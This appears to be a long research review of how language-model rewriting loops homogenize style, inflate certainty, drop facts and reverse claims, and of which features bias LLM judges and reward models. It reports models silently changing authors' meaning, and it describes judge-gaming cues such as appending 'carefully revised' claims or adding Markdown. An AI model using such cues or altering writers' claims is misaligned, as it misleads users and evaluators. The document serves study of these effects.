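Van Nuenen's results contain an apparent contradiction. Vocabulary within each story became more varied, yet the stories became more alike.

MTLD, the measure that rose by 53%, is the average number of consecutive words in a text before the share of different words drops below 0.72. It averages about 48 words for the Reddit posts in the collection, and a 53% rise would take it to about 74. Because MTLD measures how little a single text repeats its own words, it can't show whether two writers have ended up using the same ones.

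Two invented pairs show how this works:

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | I was mad. I was so mad I drove home mad. | Overwhelmed by frustration, I drove home in silence, quietly carrying that weight. |
| Writer 2 | The dog died. My dog, my old dog, he just died. | Overwhelmed by grief for my old dog, I sat in silence, quietly carrying that loss. |

The first original has 6 different words out of 11 (55%), and the second has 7 out of 11 (64%). Neither rewrite repeats a word, so their variety scores converge at 100%. The rewrites also share eight words, though the originals have none in common. The writers' repetition of "mad" and "dog" was the most distinctive thing about their sentences, and the rewriting removed it.

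Van Nuenen computed the perplexity of every text, a measure of its predictability, but didn't count shared words. He used GPT-2, an old model with no part in the rewriting. The originals averaged 22.8, GPT-5.4's rewrites 17.7, Claude's 20.7 and Gemini's 21.8. Unlike the model behind Wang and colleagues' perplexity figures, GPT-2 was given only the text itself, so the lower figures mean the prose had become more conventional.

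Correcting typos also makes a text easier to predict, which could help explain the drop in perplexity. Of the three models, Gemini raised vocabulary variety the most and lowered perplexity the least, while GPT-5.4 did the reverse. Unusual words make a text harder to predict, so a model that uses many of them offsets some of the predictability it gains from smoother sentences.

### Traces of a writer's first language

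People who write in a second language carry over habits from their first language (L1), such as leaving out articles, and software can often guess the first language from these traces. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (Utami and Sasano, 2026) used this method to look for such traces in research abstracts. If a classifier that could once tell Japanese from German authors no longer can, their writing has lost something that set the two groups apart.

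Two classifiers, built on the open models Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, were trained to sort abstracts into eight groups: American English, British English, French, German, Italian, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. The groups were inferred from authors' names and affiliations, so the labels are good guesses. The test set had 50 computational linguistics abstracts per group from each of three periods. The score is F1, which combines the share of assigned labels that are right with the share of each group's texts that the classifier finds. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would give about 0.125.

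| Period | Qwen classifier | Gemma classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2015 | 0.726 | 0.715 |
| 2016–2022 | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| 2023–2025 | 0.620 | 0.598 |

Most of the decline came before chatbots. Utami and Sasano link this earlier drop to the neural translation tools that arrived around 2016, though changes in topic or in who publishes could also have contributed. The later decline was too small to rule out chance. Chinese authors remained about as easy to identify as before.

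In a more direct test, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts under three prompts that ranged from proofreading to full revision. Each classifier was tested only on rewrites by models other than the one it was built on. F1 fell in every combination, by 0.146 to 0.354, more than it had fallen between any two periods. Even for abstracts from 2023–2025, whose signal was already weak, it fell by up to 0.263.

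But the classifiers were trained on unrewritten abstracts, so the "add two" problem applies here too. If rewriting makes every group's text unlike the training data, the classifiers will fail even if the groups remain just as distinct from one another. Utami and Sasano say that rewriting moves texts toward American English, and for older abstracts the classifier did label many rewritten British ones as American. But when GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts from 2023–2025, the Gemma classifier identified 96% of the Korean ones, while only about 22% of the abstracts it labeled Korean were Korean. It must therefore have given that label to roughly half of all the abstracts. That fits a classifier failing on unfamiliar text at least as well as it fits a move toward American English. Training a new classifier on rewritten abstracts would show how much of the signal survives.

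Their counts of grammatical features are better evidence of homogenization in the published abstracts. European authors once used "a," "an" and "the" much more often than East Asian authors, but by 2023–2025 the European rate had dropped toward the East Asian one. This narrowed the gap by moving European authors away from what one would expect of native English.

### Different models, similar answers

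Switching models may not give a writer much more variety, because different models often produce similar text. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues put 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each, and compared the answers by cosine similarity. This measure compares lists of numbers that a model generates from the texts, and it is near 1 when two texts have similar content. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues leave the cause of the similarity open.

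For comparison, Jiang and colleagues give the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2, but note that this is not a matched baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, built a stricter baseline from the original data by comparing answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, near the low end of the range for different models. Between 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues treat as a sign of convergence.

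An effect remains, because the pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often. The answers were also narrow. When models were asked for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers in Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, so without human answers nobody can say whether the models are unusually narrow. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but abandoned the sample because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

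Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, such as listing unusual uses for a fork. For the main comparison, they kept one model from each of seven developers. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's, even after allowing for differences in how the answers were structured. Individually, the models scored as well as the people or better on originality. As in the vocabulary paradox, each answer can score high while the whole collection is narrow. The tests produce short lists, however, so the similarity may not extend to prose.

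Prompts help here about as much as they did with voice. Schaeffer and colleagues found that instructions such as asking for a startling poet reduced the share of answers built on the most common idea from 48% to about 35%, but did not clearly increase the number of different ideas. In *IDEAFix* (Carichon, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), simple "think outside the box" prompts made solutions to design problems more original, but solutions from different providers' models still clustered together in meaning.

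All these models were answering from scratch, whereas a rewriter starts from an existing text, which should keep the versions further apart. The findings matter for repeated rewriting mainly because they make it less likely that switching models between rounds would restore much variety. Wang and colleagues' chains kept their two-step pattern even when four models took turns.

### From one pass to many

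Most of this evidence comes from a single pass. Van Nuenen's models rewrote each story once per prompt, and Utami and Sasano note that their experiment doesn't cover repeated editing. A single pass can show that shared drift begins with the first rewrite and doesn't require a judge, but not how far the drift goes, because later rounds start from text that is already in the model's style.

Some of the changes van Nuenen measured can't continue at the same rate over repeated rewrites. Dashes rose by 326% in one pass, and three passes at that rate would multiply them by 77. It is unclear from a single pass whether homogenization would continue. If each pass reduced the distance between stories by 9%, ten passes would leave 39% of it, but if only the first pass did so, 91% would remain.

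The long chains suggest that the answer depends on which property is measured. The early loss of similarity in Wang and colleagues' paraphrases supports the 91% figure, but in Perez and colleagues' chains, texts that started far apart in toxicity ended up close together. When texts split into two clusters, as the Llama3 models' texts did on positivity, they can grow more alike within each cluster while the overall spread stays wide. A single figure for the spread would miss this convergence.

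## Style edits that change what a text says

After three rounds, the invented library paragraph had lost its remark about the school holidays. An editor might call that a matter of style.

Calling an edit stylistic implies that the content stayed the same. A workable test is whether anyone who accepts one version has to accept the other. "I can't stop crying" and "I cannot stop crying" pass this test. "Late returns fell after we moved the desk" and "Moving the desk reduced late returns" fail it, because if the holidays caused the drop, only the first is true.

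Style and content are harder to separate when an edit deletes a hedge, removes an anecdote or makes a conclusion more balanced. Language models make all of these edits.

### A deleted hedge

Suppose a hospital newsletter says, "The new rota may reduce waiting times," and a rewriter changes this to "The new rota reduces waiting times." Removing "may" makes the sentence crisper but also changes its content. If waiting times stay the same, the rewrite is wrong, though the original is still fair.

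Other hedges carry almost no information. "I was thinking maybe we could meet on Tuesday" is a polite form of "Let's meet on Tuesday", and the shorter version doesn't mislead the reader. To tell the two kinds apart, a rewriter would need to know what evidence the writer has, and that evidence is often not in the text.

*Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in automatic peer review, used a prompt instructing a model to make scientific text more confident, with fewer hedges and more expressions of certainty, without altering the "substantive strength or scope" of the claims. A model can follow both instructions only where the hedges carried no information, but scientists often hedge because their evidence is weak.

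Confident tone is therefore a matter of both style and fact, because it shapes the reader's impression of the writer and indicates how far to trust the claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this expressed certainty from factuality, which is whether the claim is true. If the new rota does turn out to cut waiting times, "reduces" is true and would pass a fact-check, but the newsletter still presented as known something that nobody knew yet.

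In an example from their data, a radiology report listed a chronic lung disease as one possible cause of extra empty space behind a patient's breastbone. Qwen3-8B's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. The patient may well have had it, but a doctor who read only the paraphrase would have had less reason to look for other causes.

To measure how often this happens, Belem and colleagues had five models rewrite 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The models either paraphrased each sentence or adapted it for a new audience (New York Times readers for the science, patients for the radiology). GPT-5.4-mini then judged which version sounded more certain, with neither labeled as the original. It compared each pair in both orders.

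Plain paraphrasing changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences, depending on the model, and 24% to 38% of the radiology sentences. Rewriting findings as news changed the certainty of up to 75%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it.

These totals depend on a judgment that people find hard. When 129 readers compared 240 of the pairs, they agreed only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though the judge matched the readers' average better than a typical reader did. The totals also include slight shifts that many readers would miss. The direction of the shifts is firmer evidence than the totals, because the judge's random errors should be about equally common in both directions.

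Belem and colleagues also ran a bare loop of five paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one round and 40% after five. The scientific sentences changed mostly in the first round. Once a loop like this drops "may", the rewriter's input no longer shows that the word was there.

People also exaggerate claims. Belem and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that about 30% of scientific findings are exaggerated in media coverage. Clinicians who correct machine-written notes seem to weaken claims more often than they strengthen them. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' final notes across 62,811 sections. Where clinicians replaced hedging words, 3,440 sections became less certain and 2,516 became more certain. Either overconfident drafts or professional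 caution could explain this difference. About 90% of sections had no such edit.

### A removed anecdote

Removing an anecdote passes the test in only one direction. Anyone who accepts the full text also accepts the shorter one, but someone who accepts the shorter one may not accept the full text. How much this matters depends on the anecdote's purpose. In "My neighbour's brakes failed on that hill, so the speed limit should be lower", the anecdote is the reason for lowering the limit, and removing it leaves only an opinion.

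In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues compared how university students and language models revised the same 86 essays about self-driving cars. The students wrote their drafts in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised them after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The students' revisions show what each author would have done without a model.

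One student wrote that self-driving cars might sound like something from *Back to the Future*, but that companies were testing them "even as this piece is being written". Gemini, asked to expand the essay, cut both remarks and referred instead to "the relentless pursuit of technological advancement". It also added that the spread of these cars "presents a complex dual potential", which the student had not said in that passage.

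When given an open instruction to revise, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any word class by less than 5%. The models also changed the arguments. They were more likely than people to argue from statistics and logic, and less likely to argue from personal experience. Replacing personal experience with data gives readers different reasons to believe an essay's conclusion, even if the conclusion stays the same.

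### What "minimal" and "grammar" meant

The strongest claim in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* is that models change an essay's meaning even when someone asks for only light edits. The wording of the five instructions matters a great deal here:

| Name in the study | What the model was told |
|---|---|
| General | "Revise the essay." |
| Minimal | "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." |
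| Grammar | "Revise this essay for grammar." |
| Completion | Finish the essay from its first paragraph |
| Expansion | Add detail and depth to the ideas |

Under the "minimal" instruction, adjectives rose by 40% to 87% and pronouns fell by 31% to 56%. Abdulhai and colleagues measured how far each revision's mix of words moved from the first draft's, using a score that is 0 when two texts use each word at the same rate. The students' revisions scored about 0.2 to 0.3, and the three models' revisions scored 0.57 to 0.62.

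The prompt asked for a rewrite of the same length. Those figures would be alarming if it had asked for a light edit. Claude's "minimal" edits changed the vocabulary more than its general revisions did (0.57 compared with 0.48), which makes sense if "rewrite" invites more change than "revise". The experiment therefore shows what models do when a user asks for a rewrite, but not whether they can edit lightly.

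The grammar instruction did ask for grammar edits, and the changes were much smaller. Abdulhai and colleagues compared embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text) from before and after editing. Grammar edits shifted the essays by only 0.010 to 0.013 without the expert's comments, but by 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5-mini with them. The comments covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so they conflicted with the request to fix grammar. Some of the extra change probably came from attempts to follow the comments.

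A small edit can reverse a claim. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude's grammar edit removed the "perhaps" and changed the first claim to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which contradicts the conclusion.

### A more balanced conclusion

In a text about whether money leads to happiness, changing "Money does not make people happy" to "Money can contribute to happiness, but other factors matter too" gives a different answer, though it may look like a change of tone from blunt to fair-minded. The balanced answer may be better supported. A human editor who thought so could suggest it to the author, but a rewriter that makes the change without comment has changed the author's answer.

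Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on that question. They randomly assigned 45 to write alone and 55 to write with GPT-4o-mini available to use however they liked. Of those 55, 28 used it for less than 40% of their text or not at all, and the other 27 used it heavily. GPT-4o then labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The neutral share was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so a share of 30% would become about 51%.

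The result is less secure than the random assignment suggests, because participants chose how heavily to use the model. Someone with no strong opinion about money may be more likely both to write a neutral essay and to let a model do the writing. Comparing all 55 people who had access to the model with all 45 who did not would avoid this problem. Heavy users also had the model generate much of the text, so the result applies more to drafting than to revision.

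One of the light users ran something close to a revision loop. Their draft said that "money is not needed for happiness". After two rounds of suggestions from the model, the final essay said that money is "not strictly necessary for happiness". This is only one essay, and the writer may have added "strictly" without help.

The heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, but were as satisfied with them as people who had written alone. A writer's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether the text still says what the writer thinks.

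Models sometimes move a text toward one side of an argument rather than toward neutrality. Abdulhai and colleagues report that the self-driving essays shifted toward support for the technology. One student had listed objections, granted that "both sides make valid points" and then concluded in favour of the technology. GPT-5-mini's revision kept the conclusion but dropped that concession and attributed the conclusion to "a careful assessment". The evidence for a general shift consists of examples like this one, not a count of how many of the 86 essays changed sides.

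Studies also disagree on whether rewriting makes a text's emotional tone more positive or more negative. In the general revisions, Abdulhai and colleagues found 37% to 54% more positive language and 24% to 38% more negative language. *CLEAR* (Huber and Niklaus, 2025) tested older open models on improving arguments from several collections, including the same student essays, and found that the English texts became more negative overall. Huber and Niklaus warn that a shift in tone could turn an argument against something into one in favour of it. Neither study's word counts can show whether that happened.

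### Facts lost over many rounds

The self-driving essays went through one revision. Mohamed and colleagues tested what happens to facts over a hundred rounds, mainly by translating texts out of English and back. They took 450 documents of 100 to 200 words each from book summaries, film scripts and BBC news. They used two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

They measured factual loss with FActScore, which breaks a text into small statements and has a judge check each one against a trusted source. Here the source was the original document and the judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the score is the share of statements in the rewrite that the original supports. This catches invented and altered facts but not missing ones, such as a removed anecdote. A rewrite that dropped half of the document and kept the rest intact could still score close to 1.

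In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell off and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, a bus was fined $50,000 because a large rock had come loose from it. After a hundred rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a rock and an explosion. The figure 50,000 stayed in every version, but it changed from the car's value to a fine and then to a payout.

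The news articles lost facts about five times as fast when translated through Thai as when translated through French. When each round passed through both languages, with one of the two models picked at random for each step, the original supported only about 6% of the statements in the round-ten text.

Translation is a harsh test, so Mohamed and colleagues also had models rephrase 30 news articles a hundred times, with an instruction to preserve the full meaning. Similarity to the original wording dropped quickly, while factual accuracy fell more steadily and was still falling at the end. Wang and colleagues' polished texts had almost stopped changing after about seven rounds, probably because their loop always kept the most likely candidate. A text's style can therefore settle early while the text continues to lose facts.

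A lower temperature and a stricter prompt both reduced the loss. At a temperature near zero, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then stayed stable, while at 1.0 it kept falling. The stricter prompt included an instruction not to add, omit or modify any details. But Belem and colleagues found that greedy decoding, which removes randomness, made their models overstate certainty more often. Low randomness may therefore preserve names and figures while making the claims about them too strong.

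The models in the translation study had seven to nine billion parameters. Newer models do much better but still lose content. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested 19 models on pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger into separate files and merging them again. After 20 edits, GPT-4o's documents had lost about 85% of their content on average, while those edited by Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had lost an average of 25%. These tasks involved demanding restructuring of long documents, so polishing a short text would probably cause less loss.

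### Would embedding similarity register a reversed claim?

Van Nuenen had three models rewrite 300 personal stories and concluded that rewriting mainly changes form and leaves content alone. He based this on the similarity between the embeddings of each story and its rewrite, which averaged 0.90 for GPT-5.4, 0.85 for Claude and 0.84 for Gemini, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts.

An encoder, a separate model, produces the embeddings. The usual way to compare two of them, a and b, is cosine similarity:

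cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| · |b|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and the bottom is the product of the two vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), this gives (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Training commonly pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart, so the score reflects what the encoder learned to treat as related.

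Embedding similarity mostly reflects topic. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share a topic and nearly all their words, though they contradict each other. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example with a long sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, and also negating one of the two sentences raised it to 0.98. This is only one pair of sentences, and the encoder differs from van Nuenen's, but it shows that a reversed claim can score higher than a slight change of emphasis.

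*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) addresses this by training an encoder to put "I will not go to school" far from "I will go to school". The same training pulls "I will probably go to school" close to "I will go to school", on the assumption that a hedge changes the meaning less than a negation does. This ranking is reasonable, but the encoder could get better at detecting reversals and still put "may reduce" and "reduces" close together.

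Van Nuenen's comparison with random pairs is therefore an easy test to pass. It shows that a rewritten story about a breakup is still about that breakup, but not that its claims are unchanged. In one of his examples, a health-insurance executive called growth opportunities "so important in life". Gemini's version called them "ultimately what drives the most important growth in our lives", which is a much stronger claim on the same topic. A more informative baseline would be the similarity between each story and a copy with one claim reversed. If those copies scored 0.98, a rewrite's score of 0.90 would be no evidence that its claims were unchanged.

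Abdulhai and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, but the same problem weakens it. Using the same encoder, among others, they found that models moved the student essays' embeddings much further than the students did, in a shared direction, and they interpreted this as a change of meaning. But a more formal register can also move an embedding, and van Nuenen's stories with larger changes in style had slightly lower similarity to their originals (correlation −0.26). The shared direction could therefore partly or mostly reflect a shared style.

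The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they used different baselines. The rewrites are much closer to their originals than unrelated texts are, but further away than an author's own revisions would be. Neither result shows whether a claim has changed. The comparisons of certainty and the reversed conclusion about self-driving cars are better evidence that meaning does change, though they don't establish how often this happens in ordinary revision.

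A measure that compares claims can detect when an edit changes what a text says. For recipes, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the ingredients, steps and tips and compares them one by one. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. General-purpose measures, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, explained at most 25% of the variation in scores from specialised programs like this one.

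## Which features raise a judge's score

Most of the rewriters described so far worked without a judge, so those experiments can't show whether a judge would have rewarded their changes.

Finding that out takes an intervention. A favoured feature is a property of a text that raises a judge's score when someone adds it and leaves the content alone. The experimenter takes a text v, makes a version v⁺ that differs only in the feature, and has the judge score both. If J is the judge's score, then, over many texts,

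effect of the feature = average of [J(v⁺) − J(v)]

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea to define bias. Under its definition, an unbiased judge gives the same average score before and after a change only to the surface of a text.

A judge's preference for a feature can be reasonable. Most readers would agree with a judge that marks down spelling mistakes, for example. A full experiment therefore also has readers compare the two versions the judge compared, but many experiments omit this step.

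### Why a correlation is not enough

Comparing the scores of existing long and short texts is easier than changing a text's length and scoring it again, but it can make length appear to raise scores when another feature is responsible. In an invented example, a judge gives every essay 5 points, adds 2 if the essay cites evidence, and ignores length. Eight of ten long essays cite evidence, and two of ten short ones do. The long essays average 6.6 points and the short ones 5.4, so length seems to be worth 1.2 points, even though padding a short essay would not raise its score.

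*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) studied this mistake in reward models. A reward model gives a text a single score, which developers use to train chatbots or to choose among their answers. Reward models are similar to chat models given judging instructions, but findings about one may not hold for the other.

Having a language model rewrite each text to change only the feature being studied can also mislead researchers, because the model changes other things too. Reber and colleagues showed this by adding typos to film reviews, but only to those that began with a vowel, and then having GPT-4o change how each review began. One review started "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr" and scored −7.6. GPT-4o's version, which started with "Great", scored −5.6. A researcher who compared the two would conclude that opening with a vowel lowers the score by two points, even though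 GPT-4o had also corrected the spelling.

The solution is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o rewrote the review again so that it began with "It", as the original had, and the typos stayed fixed. This third version scored −5.6, the same as the second, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero. That is surely right, since there is no reason to expect a vowel to change a reward model's score.

The method works if the rewriter's side effects are the same in both directions and if they add to the score independently of the feature. The first condition is harder to meet for length, because a rewriter may add an example when it lengthens a text and delete a hedge when it shortens one. With that caveat, Reber and colleagues found that several leading reward models responded much less to length than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggested. They conclude that "length bias" in reward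 models may be mostly an artifact of the simple comparison.

Rewriting twice is also useful for studying revision loops, because after the first round the judge compares one rewrite with another.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues drew attention to the effect of length in 2023. They took 23 chatbot answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the longer version for 21 of the 23 answers, while GPT-4 preferred it for two. The test didn't need human ratings, because it is hard to imagine a reader who would want the same list twice. The gap between the models also suggested that stronger judges might not favor this kind of repetition.

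*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models as judges between April and June 2025. For 50 questions, each judge compared a short answer, averaging 64 words, with an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer minus the share in which it picked the shorter, so +0.40 could mean 70% against 30%. In a second test, the judges compared 25 complete answers with copies that stopped after about 40% of the text.

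| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Picked the complete answer over the cut one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the longer answer about 70% of the time when the extra words were filler and every time when they added content. The last column can't separate these two influences by itself, because a judge that always picked the longer text would also score 100% there. The difference between the two columns shows that Gemini favors longer answers but also responds to content.

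With only 50 pairs and no ties, chance alone can move a score by about 0.27 in either direction. Claude's apparent preference for brevity could be due to chance, and Gemini Flash's preference for length is borderline. Also, in 16 of the pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original, so the longer text wasn't always the padded one.

Soumik found that requiring judges to reason step by step before deciding did not clearly move any of them toward shorter answers. GPT-4o's score went from −0.04 to +0.26 and Claude's from −0.12 to +0.06, though each shift could be due to chance.

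Xu and colleagues tested a gentler change by having a model add a few explanatory or transitional phrases to answers to nine sets of 500 questions. Llama-3.1-8B scored both versions from 1 to 10. The additions raised the average score by 0.04 to 0.32 points, depending on the question set, and by about 0.16 overall. Readers who compared the versions judged the quality unchanged.

The 0.16-point increase can't be compared directly with Soumik's +0.44 because the two numbers measure different things. A judge might rate one answer only a tenth of a point higher than another and still pick it every time it compares the two. Pairwise results show how consistent a preference is but reveal little about its size. Consistency matters more than size in a loop that keeps the winner of each comparison.

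Reward models differ even on whether they favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school maths problems, using solutions that a model had made at least two to three times longer. DeBERTa, an older model, chose the correct solution over a wrong one 83.7% of the time when the correct one was wordy, but only 49.5% when it was concise. The other four did better when the correct solution was concise, one of them by 25 points. Developers worried about length bias may have trained some reward models to resist it. Reber and colleagues found that one such model's preference for length had weakened less than it first appeared, and that the model may also have started to penalise complex answers.

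Whether readers share the judges' preference for longer answers depends on what the extra words add. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) summarises an argument that longer answers win mainly because they carry more information, in which case the judge would be right to prefer them. However, *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models on pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as equally good, and every model still picked the longer answer significantly more often. The people's ratings already accounted for any useful information, so the judges' preference for length is harder to defend.

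The *AudioJudge* result barely changed the ranking of the systems under test, because ties made up only about a fifth of the pairs. Close pairs are probably far more common in a revision loop. Soumik didn't ask readers about the padded answers, so nobody knows how many would also have preferred them. Some leaderboards now correct for length statistically.

### Polish and formatting

Formatting is easier to vary than prose because a researcher can add headings and bullet points without changing the words. Soumik's largest effects came from the formatting test. Each judge compared 50 answers in plain prose with the same answers in Markdown, a simple code for headings, bullet points and bold type, and saw every pair in both orders. On the same scale as before, a judge that always picks Markdown scores +1.00.

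| Judge | All topics | Maths and reasoning | Factual questions | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.90 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.80 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | +1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.70 | +0.10 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | +0.40 | −0.45 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred Markdown overall. All five favoured it least for creative writing, where GPT-4o preferred plain prose. Each topic had only ten questions, so the figures for individual topics are rough, but the pattern is plausible because headings help in a worked solution and interrupt a story. Many texts that people revise, such as letters and essays, are closer to creative writing than to maths, so the overall figures probably exaggerate how much formatting matters in ordinary revision.

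Soumik and one other reader compared 30 of the pairs themselves. They chose Markdown 57% of the time, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The two readers agreed on only 53% of pairs, close to a coin toss. With 60 verdicts, the readers' figure could easily be off by ten points, which would close much of the gap with the judge at 73% but not with the one at 97%. Requiring step-by-step reasoning reduced the judges' preference for Markdown but did not remove it, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini Pro.

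Other tests show how hard it is to isolate the effect of formatting. *VoirDire* (2026) reuses a set of answers that GPT-4 had decorated with headings, bold type and emojis, and notes that these rewrites sometimes rephrase or expand the answer. Some of the apparent effect of formatting could therefore come from length. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) adds only a single bullet mark in front of a factual answer and asks judges which version is more faithful, but the result still depends on the answer's length. The two versions also always appear in the same order, so a judge's preference for first or second place could affect the result.

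Researchers have given less attention to how polished the prose is. In the example above from Reber and colleagues' film reviews, correcting the typos raised the reward model's score by two points, and the distortion grew as they added more typos. The test didn't include human readers, but few would prefer the version with typos.

In a test closer to what rewriters do, Xu and colleagues had a model insert a few "objective, neutral, and scholarly" terms into each answer. Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by 0.02 to 0.34 points, about 0.17 on average, and readers again saw no change in quality. This is a small case of score inflation, a rise in a judge's score that readers do not confirm.

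A much bigger rise came from adding a sentence that claimed the answer had been polished. Xu and colleagues appended a statement such as "This response has been carefully revised and professionally refined" to an otherwise unchanged answer. Llama-3.1-8B's scores rose by 0.41 to 1.15 points, about 0.78 on average, and only the added claim can explain the increase.

The figure comes from a small model, and larger judges seem much less affected by such changes. Xu and colleagues tested seven judges on five kinds of favourable change, including the extra phrases, the scholarly terms and the claim of refinement. Averaged over the five, scores rose by 0.24 points for Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.02 for GPT-4.1, a rise indistinguishable from zero. Unless the other changes lowered GPT-4.1's scores, the claim of refinement added at most about a tenth of a point.

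Unfavourable changes had a stronger effect on every judge than favourable ones. They included notes saying that most reviewers found the answer unhelpful, or that an outdated model had written it. Average scores fell by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 for the others. Many of these cues are claims about a text, so they provide little direct evidence about style. Still, if judges penalise more readily than they reward, a rewriter could gain more by removing features that lower the score than by adding features that raise it.

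Readers without expert training seem to value smoothness too. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts and lay readers compared literary passages by human writers with passages by AI. The lay readers justified their choices by saying that a passage "flows well" or was "easier to follow". When the AI passages came from a prompted model with no special training, experts preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time and lay readers only 44.0%. The passages differed in many ways besides polish, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of polish. But the gap between the two groups means that a judge could match lay readers' taste and still be far from the experts'.

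### Confident tone

Hedges are especially hard to study with the intervention test, because removing "may" often changes what a text claims. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) avoids most of this problem by giving the judge a factual question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asking whether the candidate is correct. Hedging should not affect the verdict, since a correct answer that begins with "I'm not sure, but" is still correct.

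The researchers took answers to 2,000 questions from GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. GPT-4o then made two versions of each answer, one with a phrase expressing certainty, such as "I am confident that", and one with a phrase expressing doubt. The phrases came from lists of those language models use most, and people checked that they fitted naturally. The table gives the share of correct GPT-4 answers that each judge accepted as correct.

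| Judge | No added phrase | Phrase of certainty | Phrase of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o penalized answers that expressed doubt. When a hedge was added, GPT-4o rejected just over a fifth of the correct answers it had accepted without one. For the Bing answers, its acceptance of correct answers fell less, from 88.9% to 82.3%. The penalty varied a great deal between judges, and GPT-4-turbo, an older model than GPT-4o, slightly preferred the hedged answers.

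In the middle column, phrases of certainty didn't help any judge accept a correct answer, and they made some judges less likely to accept one. Most of these judges favoured a plain statement with no comment on its own certainty. A rewriter that turns "may reduce waiting times" into "reduces waiting times" moves the sentence toward that plain form, and Belem and colleagues found that most models shift certainty in this direction. Adding "undoubtedly" would move the sentence away from the plain form.

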